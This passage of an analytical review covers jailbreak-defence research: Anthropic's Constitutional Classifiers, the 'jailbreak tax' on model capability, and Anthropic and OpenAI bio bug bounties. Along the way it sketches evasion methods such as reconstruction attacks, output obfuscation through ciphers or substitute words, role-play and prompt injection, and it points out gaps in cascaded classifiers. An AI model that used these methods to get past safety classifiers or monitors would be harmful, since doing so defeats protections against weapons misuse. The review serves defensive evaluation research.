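| Attackers | 183 people, adaptive | 10,000 synthetic prompts, fixed |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% success, against 86% without classifiers |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to sell. Nobody had put that much effort into attacking the version that refuses less than 1%. The prototype should be much harder to jailbreak, so its result can't be assumed to hold for the less restrictive version.

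The lower-compute version's narrower scope also helps to explain its low refusal rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. It also let through fewer of the sampled red-team prompts than the prototype, but participants had written those prompts to attack the prototype. In a public demo in February 2025, people attacked a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

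### The weaknesses of the first generation

Cunningham and colleagues found two new kinds of attack on the first-generation classifiers. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces inside a larger text and have the model put them together, so the input classifier has little to detect. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, for example with substitute names or metaphors, so the output classifier receives text that looks harmless without the prompt. Attackers can combine the two.

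Both kinds of jailbreak tend to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces capability even less.

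### The exchange classifier

The second generation replaces the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, along with the prompt. This makes output obfuscation harder, because the prompt often reveals what the substitute names or metaphors mean. It also helps against reconstruction, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a way that looks like a cipher, which the classifier has learned to flag.

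Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it unchanged. The new system needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair of input and output classifiers, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

McKenzie and colleagues chose separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, which miss attacks that only make sense when the two are read together. An exchange classifier reads both, but this means the attacker's prompt can influence its verdict on the answer. In Anthropic's tests, attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier than in the separate pair, but the numbers are too small to settle which design is more robust.

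### The two-stage cascade

The cascade reduces the compute needed to run the classifiers. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can have many false alarms without annoying users because it never blocks an exchange itself. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested first, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic.

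This system needed 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier alone. Much of the saving came from a newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline, which would have cut computing needs by a factor of three without a cascade.

When separate classifiers check the input and the output, an attack has to get past both, because either can block it. In a cascade, the second stage sees only what the first stage escalates, so an attack has to get past only one of them. If the first stage fails to escalate 3% of attacks, the system will miss at least 3%, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. This protects against attacks that resemble the ones in those data.

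### The linear probe

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for the constant. A standard function then turns z_t into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

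Two changes made the probe much more accurate. The first was averaging z over 16 consecutive tokens in training, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which is easier to store. The second was a training loss that gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. The weighted loss lets the probe call the opening harmless without penalty, but penalises confident false alarms heavily.

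The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

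On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores did better than either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. The Haiku classifier's scores were less closely correlated with the probe's than with the other separate classifier's, which fits Yang's finding that defense layers of different kinds miss fewer of the same attacks.

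Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible, but the comparison of probes and classifiers used a fixed set of attacks that were not aimed at the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers. Because it depends on one model's activations, a developer has to train a new probe for each model, and customers who use a model only through an API can't build one.

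In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides whether to block the exchange using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

### Cost, refusals and robustness compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their rebuilt version of the first generation. We calculated the intervals in the last column from the published counts, assuming that each discovery was independent of the others.

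| System | Model guarded | Classifier compute (first generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.001–0.032 |
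| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in compute. The compute column compares the classifiers only with each other. According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the lower-compute system of 2025.

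The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the 0.38% was a difference in refusals on 5,000 conversations, too small to be statistically significant, while the 0.05% is the share of queries the final system flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a shadow deployment where the classifiers judged real traffic without affecting what users saw. The final system refused about a third less often than the rebuilt first generation, but more often than the two intermediate systems.

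A rate of 0.05% means the system refuses one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may be harmful, so the rate of false alarms could be slightly lower. As in 2025, an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often the system refuses chemists and biologists, and Cunningham and colleagues do not give a separate rate for them.

### What the vulnerability rate measures

Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. They calculate the number of such attacks per thousand queries from red-teamers. They count only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who used the free access for something else.

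The final system's rate of 0.00505 per thousand measures how much searching it took to find a serious jailbreak. It doesn't mean that one attack in 198,000 gets through, because someone who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it and share it with others, and nearly all of those later uses would succeed until Anthropic fixed the weakness.

The counts are also too small to rank the systems with confidence. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate, and its interval runs from almost zero to 0.028, which includes the first generation's rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across them would be in the final system.

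Queries are also an uneven measure of effort. Red-teamers sent the final system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 per hour, which suggests that some used automated tools. A script that sends thousands of slight variations makes a system look more robust than a person who thinks for an hour before each query. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000 and reduced the rewards for less universal attacks. The samples probably made it easier to find vulnerabilities, while the smaller rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered only six or seven questions.

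Each count treats an attack that works on six questions as equally serious to one that works on all eight. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first generation produced answers to all eight questions with half the detail, as did one of the two in the exchange classifier. None did in the last two systems, which is better evidence of progress than the rates are.

The results for the time needed to find a vulnerability are less consistent. The finder of the only attack on the final system reported that it took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems, but the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The 30 hours is also shorter than the mean of 33 hours for the two-stage cascade and the 100 hours taken by the universal attack on the exchange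 classifier.

The four systems also protect three different models, each with its own refusal training. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the earlier research found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. The table of safeguards on the prototype partly supports this, since refusal training stopped few attacks there. Still, each rate is for a model combined with its classifiers, and nobody has measured Sonnet 4.5 with the first generation of classifiers or Sonnet 3.7 with the last.

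### Testing by outsiders

Anthropic designed these systems, chose the questions, wrote the grading method and reported the results. Cunningham and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so reviewers have examined the paper but would not have attacked the classifiers. Participants in the bounty programmes were independent of Anthropic, though they worked under its rules and its definition of success.

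The most informative outside result appears in a footnote. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. Another version of the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the conference's website, presents the cascade as the production-grade system and cites the absence of a successful universal attack as evidence that it protects the model. No universal jailbreak was found in the final system either, but it was tested with only about a third as many queries, so that result on its own is weaker evidence than the cascade's bounty result, which the experts overturned.

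Haize Labs, Gray Swan and UK AISI attacked prototypes of the first-generation classifiers. UK AISI, FAR.AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked versions of the second. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI and UK AISI evaluated several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. CyberScoop reported that the government researchers who worked with Anthropic and OpenAI had access to models, classifiers and training data, which is far more than an ordinary attacker has. Neither paper gives these testers' results for each system separately, so they can't be compared with the bounty figures.

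UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. This presumably includes Anthropic's classifiers, which the team had tested. The report also states that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a UK AISI researcher said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model is unnamed, but one would expect a gap like this from classifiers that cover only a narrow set of weapons.

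## Twenty-eight jailbreaks scored for evasion and for lost capability

Jailbreaks can lower a model's accuracy, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4, so an attacker can get past a classifier and still receive poor answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured both effects for 28 jailbreaks, reporting how often the company's deployed classifier missed the attacks and how much of its ability the model kept.

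### How to measure lost capability

Few testers can check whether an answer about a biological weapon is correct, and a poor answer doesn't show whether the jailbreak weakened the model or the model lacked the knowledge to begin with. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the StrongREJECT requests, tested the model's ability separately from whether it would answer. It tested jailbroken harmful prompts on a model that doesn't refuse such requests, and jailbroken harmless prompts on a model with refusal training. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce ability in both tests.

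Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the effect its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

*The Jailbreak Tax* tested eight jailbreaks on models that had been made to refuse harmless biology and maths questions, and checked the answers against the known solutions. The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and an attack's success at overcoming refusals did not predict how much accuracy was lost.

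Zhu and colleagues use the same formula, except that they divide the correct answers by all the questions in the test, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left out questions that the model refused. This counts a jailbroken model's refusals as wrong answers, so some of the tax Zhu and colleagues report may come from refusals rather than lost ability.

### The attacks, models and questions

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 15 came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, five came from expert testers at UK AISI and its US counterpart, and eight were already public. Nineteen hide the request in an encoding, from Base64 and Morse code to much more elaborate ciphers, and some of these also make the model encode its answer. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection or text that an algorithm has optimised.

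Zhu and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested Opus 4.6 again at maximum thinking effort. They used five multiple-choice tests as proxies for weapons work. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, WMDP Bio covers knowledge relevant to biological weapons, VCT Text covers virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step DNA cloning work.

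For every combination of model, test and jailbreak, the researchers tried ten prompting strategies and kept the best score. With some strategies the model answers at once, while with others it reasons at length or criticises its first attempt. No strategy scored best in more than about 20% of the combinations, and using only one would have understated the jailbroken models' accuracy by several points for most jailbreaks. Keeping the best of ten scores on the same questions inflates the result a little, because the best score is partly luck. But the researchers did the same for the model without a jailbreak, so the inflation should roughly cancel when the scores are compared.

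### The tax by model and by task

The accuracies that Zhu and colleagues publish give these mean losses over the 28 jailbreaks:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | VCT Text | ProtocolQA | WMDP Bio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 31% | 32% | 30% | 33% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 30% | 34% | 18% | 14% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 11% | 10% | 18.6% |
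| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 17% | 11% | 6% | 7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 12% | 4% | 6% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 7.7% |

Most of the 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking comes from CloningScenarios. The mean over the other four tests is about 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also the least reliable of the five, because it probably has only 33 questions and one answer moves the score by three points. Every score without a jailbreak is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests that number of questions.

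The same test shows that a model with a high tax can still be capable. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on CloningScenarios from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak, and from 62.7% to 73.2% with one. The tax rose from 17% to 25% because accuracy improved more without the jailbreak. The accuracy that remains under a jailbreak is therefore a better first measure of misuse risk than the tax. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher under jailbreaks, on average, than Sonnet 4.5 did without them.

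Multiple-choice tests also make the tax look smaller than it would be on open questions. A model that can't read an encoded question can still guess, and on a four-option test such as WMDP Bio it will be right about a quarter of the time. Measured only on accuracy above 25%, Haiku 4.5's loss on WMDP Bio rises from 33% to 47%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking rises only from 2.3% to 3.2%. In at least some of the strategies, the model also saw the answer options in plain text, so it could sometimes pick a plausible one without decoding the question, which it couldn't do with an open request for a weapon recipe.

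Jailbroken models tended to lose more capability on tests that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each test depends on reasoning by comparing a model's best score with its score when it had to answer immediately. This difference averaged 1 point on WMDP Bio, about 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT Text, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across the models, the mean jailbreak tax was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

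For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between reasoning demand and tax was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five tests, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the published accuracies give a correlation of only 0.60, and the model lost slightly less on GPQA Diamond than on VCT Text. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the difficulty of maths problems and the tax.

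### Why the tax shrinks as models improve

Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, but a few remained hard for every model.

For jailbreaks without an encoding, by contrast, the tax falls sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and mostly stays below 10% from there on. The model has nothing to decode and only has to find the real question among the surrounding instructions. Zhu and colleagues leave the mechanism for later work.

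Jailbreaks that add more text also tend to reduce the model's capability more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This holds both among encodings and among the other attacks. How unusual the text is does not predict the loss, which suggests that a long, repetitive cipher reduces capability more than a short, strange one.

Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger models did not lose less capability when jailbroken. Most of their jailbreaks reduced Llama 3.1's performance about as much at 405 billion parameters as at 8 billion. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues saw the largest losses from attacks in which a second language model writes a new context around the question, and a stronger target may not be able to undo the confusion this causes. Zhu and colleagues used templates and encodings that need no second model. An encoding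 usually preserves every letter of the question, so a model that learns to decode it recovers the whole question.

Another reason may be that the earlier study did not include capable enough models. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.8% on the biology questions from WMDP in that study, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scored 82.2%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts, but the models that Nikolić and colleagues compared may all lie in the range where the tax is high. The newer study covers only Claude models and predates Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the trend has continued, the tax on those two models is lower still.

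### What the deployed classifier missed

Zhu and colleagues tested evasion on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the three models in the study that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and ran the latest deployed exchange classifier on each prompt together with the model's answer.

Most of the attacks evaded the classifier close to 0% of the time, whether they reduced the model's capability very little or a great deal. Some complex encodings evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One prompt injection evaded it 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. The best attack on the two measures combined was an automated one from UK AISI researchers, which is not in the table below. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and lowered scores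 on the question-answering tests by less than 5%.

Multiplying the evasion rate by the share of accuracy that survives gives a rough combined score:

| Attack | Evasion | Accuracy kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple encodings, such as Base64 | almost none | nearly all, on the stronger models | almost none |
| Complex encodings | 52–92% | about 67% | about 35–61% |
| One prompt injection | 84% (two models) | 86–90% | about 72–76% |

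The best complex encoding ranks above the prompt injection on evasion alone. On accuracy kept, the simple encodings rank first and the complex ones last. Multiplying the two scores puts the prompt injection first and the simple encodings last. A tester who had only the bare model and wanted to know which jailbreaks yield useful answers would therefore worry most about the simple encodings, which the deployed classifier already stops.

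Multiplying the two scores assumes that evading the classifier and answering well are unrelated. The study's data can't confirm this, because evasion was measured on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless ones. The product also counts a blocked attempt and a wrong answer as equally bad for the attacker. An attacker usually knows when an attempt is blocked and can often try again, unless account rules intervene. A wrong answer is worse for someone without the expertise to recognise it. For a patient attacker with little knowledge, accuracy should therefore count for more than it does in the product, and giving it more weight would widen the prompt injection's lead over the complex encodings.

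The evasion rates are imprecise because each comes from only 25 prompts. A rate of 92% (23 of 25) has a 95% interval of about 75% to 98%, and a rate of 84% (21 of 25) has one of about 65% to 94%, so the order of the best complex encoding and the prompt injection could easily be the reverse. An attack that never evaded the classifier in the test could still have a true rate of up to about 13%, which would be a serious weakness if an attacker could easily retry. These intervals also assume that the 25 prompts are a random sample of harmful biology requests, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

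The researchers counted every unblocked exchange as an evasion, without reporting whether the model had given a harmful answer. A model that fails to decode a complex cipher may produce nonsense, which a classifier has little reason to block. Xin and colleagues' pass rate has the same problem. It matters most for the complex encodings, because models fail to read them most often. For these attacks, the true rate of harmful, unblocked answers may be well below the 52% to 92% counted as evasions.

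Anthropic already had most of these jailbreaks from its bounty programme and its government testers, and may have trained the current classifier on some of them. Like the 0% for the Gemma 2 pipeline, the near-zero evasion rates are therefore weak evidence about new attacks. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because Zhu and colleagues withheld the full templates, a reasonable precaution with attacks of this kind.

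### A preliminary test with an agent

The results so far are for single questions. Zhu and colleagues also ran nine of the jailbreaks, five of them encodings, on an internal test in which an AI agent does open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating some of the work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals should explain little of the lost capability.

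The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average with one, a relative loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues put the same model's loss on the single-question tests at 8% to 15%. The agent's loss ranged from 1.7% under one simple cipher to 75.6% under an attack that uses no encoding, so trouble with decoding can't fully explain it.

Small losses may compound over long tasks, as in Sharma and colleagues' model of a weapon made in many steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time finishes about 35% of tasks. A jailbreak that removes 12% of its accuracy at each step lowers the completion rate to about 10%, and one that removes a third lowers it to 0.6%. The effect should be smaller for agents that can repair some mistakes.

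The agent also often failed to stay in code. When the researchers first applied the encodings, it decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. They then prompted it to stay in code throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the jailbreak. A monitor in a deployed system would probably have caught these runs, so the test gives little evidence of how well a disguised agent works.

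The 40% could be too high or too low. An agent that really stayed in code might do worse, while an attacker who put more work into adapting the jailbreaks might lose less capability. The researchers tried one adaptation of each jailbreak, on 30 tasks, and call the results preliminary.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the tax in a safety case, the argument that a model's safeguards make it safe enough to release. They would allow a discount only where someone has measured the tax for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Their question-answering results support this, because a developer who assumed Haiku 4.5's 33% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking would have overstated the loss about fourfold. For agents, nobody yet has a figure that a developer could safely use.

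## Bug bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's bug bounty programme supplied 15 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues scored, and a bounty is also a robustness test itself. Participants attack the model with its classifiers running and can change their approach after every failure, so the result describes adaptive attacks on something close to the deployed system. The result is a number of winners and hours, so converting it to a success rate requires deciding which participants to count and what counts as winning.

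### Anthropic's public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader, Claude with special instructions, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and passed it if the two shared enough detail.

339 participants passed at least one level. They held more than 300,000 chats with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Sharma and colleagues judged one of the four methods, found by a team of two, to be a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline because its author had to put parts of the answer into the prompt for the last question and rework the method for some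 of the other questions. The remaining two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not qualify as universal.

On the third day, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes. Anthropic then also paid the other two, for a total of $55,000, or about $15 per estimated hour of work by the 339 participants.

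The most successful strategies included using ciphers to hide the answer from the output classifier, substituting harmless words for harmful ones, prompt injection and role-play. Participants often set up the role-play in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Users of a chat app usually can't write a system prompt, so in this respect the demo was closer to Claude's API than to Claude.ai.

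The 339 participants are only those who passed at least one level of the demo. In total, 13,960 people tried it, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. Anthropic left out the rest because it wanted to know how the system held up against people with some jailbreaking experience. That is reasonable, since many of the others were probably just curious, but it raises the rate of universal jailbreaks from 1 in 13,960 (0.007%) to 1 in 339 (0.3%).

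Anthropic names two ways the demo was easier to attack than a real product. Participants quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a product, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain the classifiers against new attacks.

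Other differences made the demo harder than a real attack. Participants had one week and needed answers to all eight questions, while a real attacker can take months and may need help with only a few steps.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. With only four winners, even a small error rate could matter, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. This did not change the number of winners.

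### OpenAI's invited biology bounties

OpenAI runs its jailbreak bounties by invitation. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten with several prompts. Testing began at the end of July 2025.

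OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same prizes and number of questions, but the prompt now also had to work without setting off OpenAI's moderation checks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June. It reduced the challenge to five biology questions, and a single prompt had to get the model to answer all of them from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It no longer listed a prize for using several prompts, though it could still pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent, was in scope. Because one model can have different safeguards in different products, a result from Codex Desktop would not necessarily hold for ChatGPT or the API.

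On 9 July, the day it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). It added the new model and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on 27 July.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any of these bounties. Its announcements do not give the number of participants, hours or winners. OpenAI cites external jailbreak testing in the GPT-5.6 system card and in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, but it does not mention the bounties in the card's account of safeguard testing or in the overview.

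The July announcement is weak evidence that nobody had yet won the full reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Under the original terms, only the first universal jailbreak would earn that reward, so raising it would make little sense if someone had already won. But OpenAI may have decided to pay for more than one.

When OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety bounty in March 2026, it put jailbreaks out of scope and pointed researchers to its invitation-only private campaigns. The public programme pays for ways around account bans, controls on automated use and the signals OpenAI uses to decide how far to trust an account, but not for ways around the deployed system's refusals and classifiers.

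### What counted as a win

| | Anthropic's demo | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Open to anyone | Vetted applicants | Vetted applicants | Vetted applicants |
| Questions | 8, chemical weapons | 10, biology and chemistry | 10, biology and chemistry | 5, biology |
| Method for the top prize | One strategy, with at most small changes | One prompt, clean chat | One prompt, clean chat | One prompt, clean chat |
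| Triggering moderation | No published rule | No published rule | Disqualifies | Disqualifies |
| Level of detail | Enough overlap with an unguarded model's answer | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Top prize | $20,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| Published result | Four passed, one universal jailbreak | None | None | None |

All four bounties required answers to every question for the top prize, which makes success rarer than under the thresholds some researchers use. Under the 75% threshold Timm and colleagues use, seven of the eight questions in Anthropic's demo would have been enough, so six participants would have met it instead of four. Meeting that threshold would not establish whether the two additional participants used a single method.

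The number of questions also affects how hard a bounty is to win. If a prompt gets an answer to each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets five answers in a row 59% of the time but ten in a row only 35% of the time. All else being equal, the GPT-5.5 bounty, with five questions, was therefore easier to win than the GPT-5 bounty, with ten, and a lack of winners would be more reassuring. But OpenAI hasn't published the questions or said how much detail an answer needed, so the bounties may have differed in other ways.

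OpenAI's requirement of a single prompt from a clean chat is stricter than Anthropic's requirement of one strategy, which a participant could adapt slightly to each question. OpenAI's wording seems to exclude attacks that escalate gradually over a long conversation, although a real attacker could use them. A bounty without a winner would therefore provide little evidence about how well the system resists such attacks.

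The moderation condition brings the test closer to the deployed system, because a prompt has to get past both the model and the checks around it. It also fits OpenAI's argument in the GPT-5.6 system card that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down considerably. A user whose prompt set off the checks each time would soon lose their account.

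However, the condition can also disqualify attacks that do harm. If a prompt gets full answers to all five questions and a slower check flags the conversation a minute later, the participant loses, but a real attacker would already have the answers. A bounty report should therefore distinguish prompts that the system blocked from prompts that it only flagged afterwards.

Participants also need to know whether they have triggered moderation. They can see when an answer is blocked, but they wouldn't know that their account had been flagged unless OpenAI told them. OpenAI's published terms don't specify whether it will. This feedback could make a large difference, as it probably did when McKenzie and colleagues attacked the Gemma 2 pipeline with and without knowing which layer had blocked a request.

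OpenAI has given other testers much more feedback. The four private red-teaming organisations that tested GPT-5.6 could see the classifiers' labels in real time and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. UK AISI had similar access and could also see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to preserve the model's capabilities. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

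Access is one reason these results don't carry over directly to the biology bounties. Another is that the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases on OpenAI's own set of difficult test cases. OpenAI also describes an earlier round of biology testing in which UK AISI could study prototypes of the safeguards and have some switched off to test the rest separately. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how long an ordinary attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

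### When nobody wins

A bounty that nobody wins still puts a limit on how likely its participants were to succeed, provided that their number is known. In Anthropic's earlier bounty on its prototype classifiers, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. Suppose each had the same chance p of finding one, independently of the others. The chance that nobody succeeds is then

(1 − p)^183

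This equals 5% when p is about 1.6%. With 95% confidence, then, each participant's chance was below 1.6%.

The demo had a winner, but it supports almost the same limit. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 1.6%. If each participant in the prototype bounty had also had a 0.3% chance, there would have been a 58% chance that nobody won. The result is similar when counted by hours. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of work on the prototype (the low end of Anthropic's estimate) would have produced none about 44% of the time.

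The prototype's high refusal rate should have made it harder to break, but the number of winners isn't enough to confirm this. The two groups also differ because Anthropic counted people in the prototype bounty based on how active they had been, but counted people in the demo only if they had passed a level.

The limit of 1.6% applies to every participant only if they were all equally skilled. If their skills differed, it limits only their average chance of winning, and the best participants' chances could have been much higher. For example, if only three of the 183 had any real chance, each of them could have had a 63% chance of winning, and there would still have been a 5% chance that nobody won. An attacker as skilled as those three would be a serious threat despite the low average.

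The calculation also assumes that participants fail independently. In practice, people start from the same published jailbreaks and share ideas. If the 183 participants had formed ten groups, and everyone in each group had tried the same things, the bounty would have amounted to ten independent attempts, and the upper limit would be about 26%. Shared mistakes, such as everyone overlooking the same kind of cipher, also reduce the effective number of independent attempts, even if the participants never talk to each other.

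A bounty's result also depends on how long it runs. If Anthropic had ended its demo after five days, it could have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels. If all 339 participants had joined by then, the 95% upper limit on the rate of passing would have been 0.9%. Two days later the rate was 1.2%. The limit would have been correct for five days of effort, but a reader could easily have assumed it applied regardless of how long people tried.

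Four successes in the last two days are unlikely to be a coincidence. If each had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of this would be under 1%. Participants probably learned from their failures and needed several days to work through the levels. The prize money announced on the third day may also have brought in more skilled people or led others to keep going. The chance of success per hour rose over the week, so extrapolating from the early rate would underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

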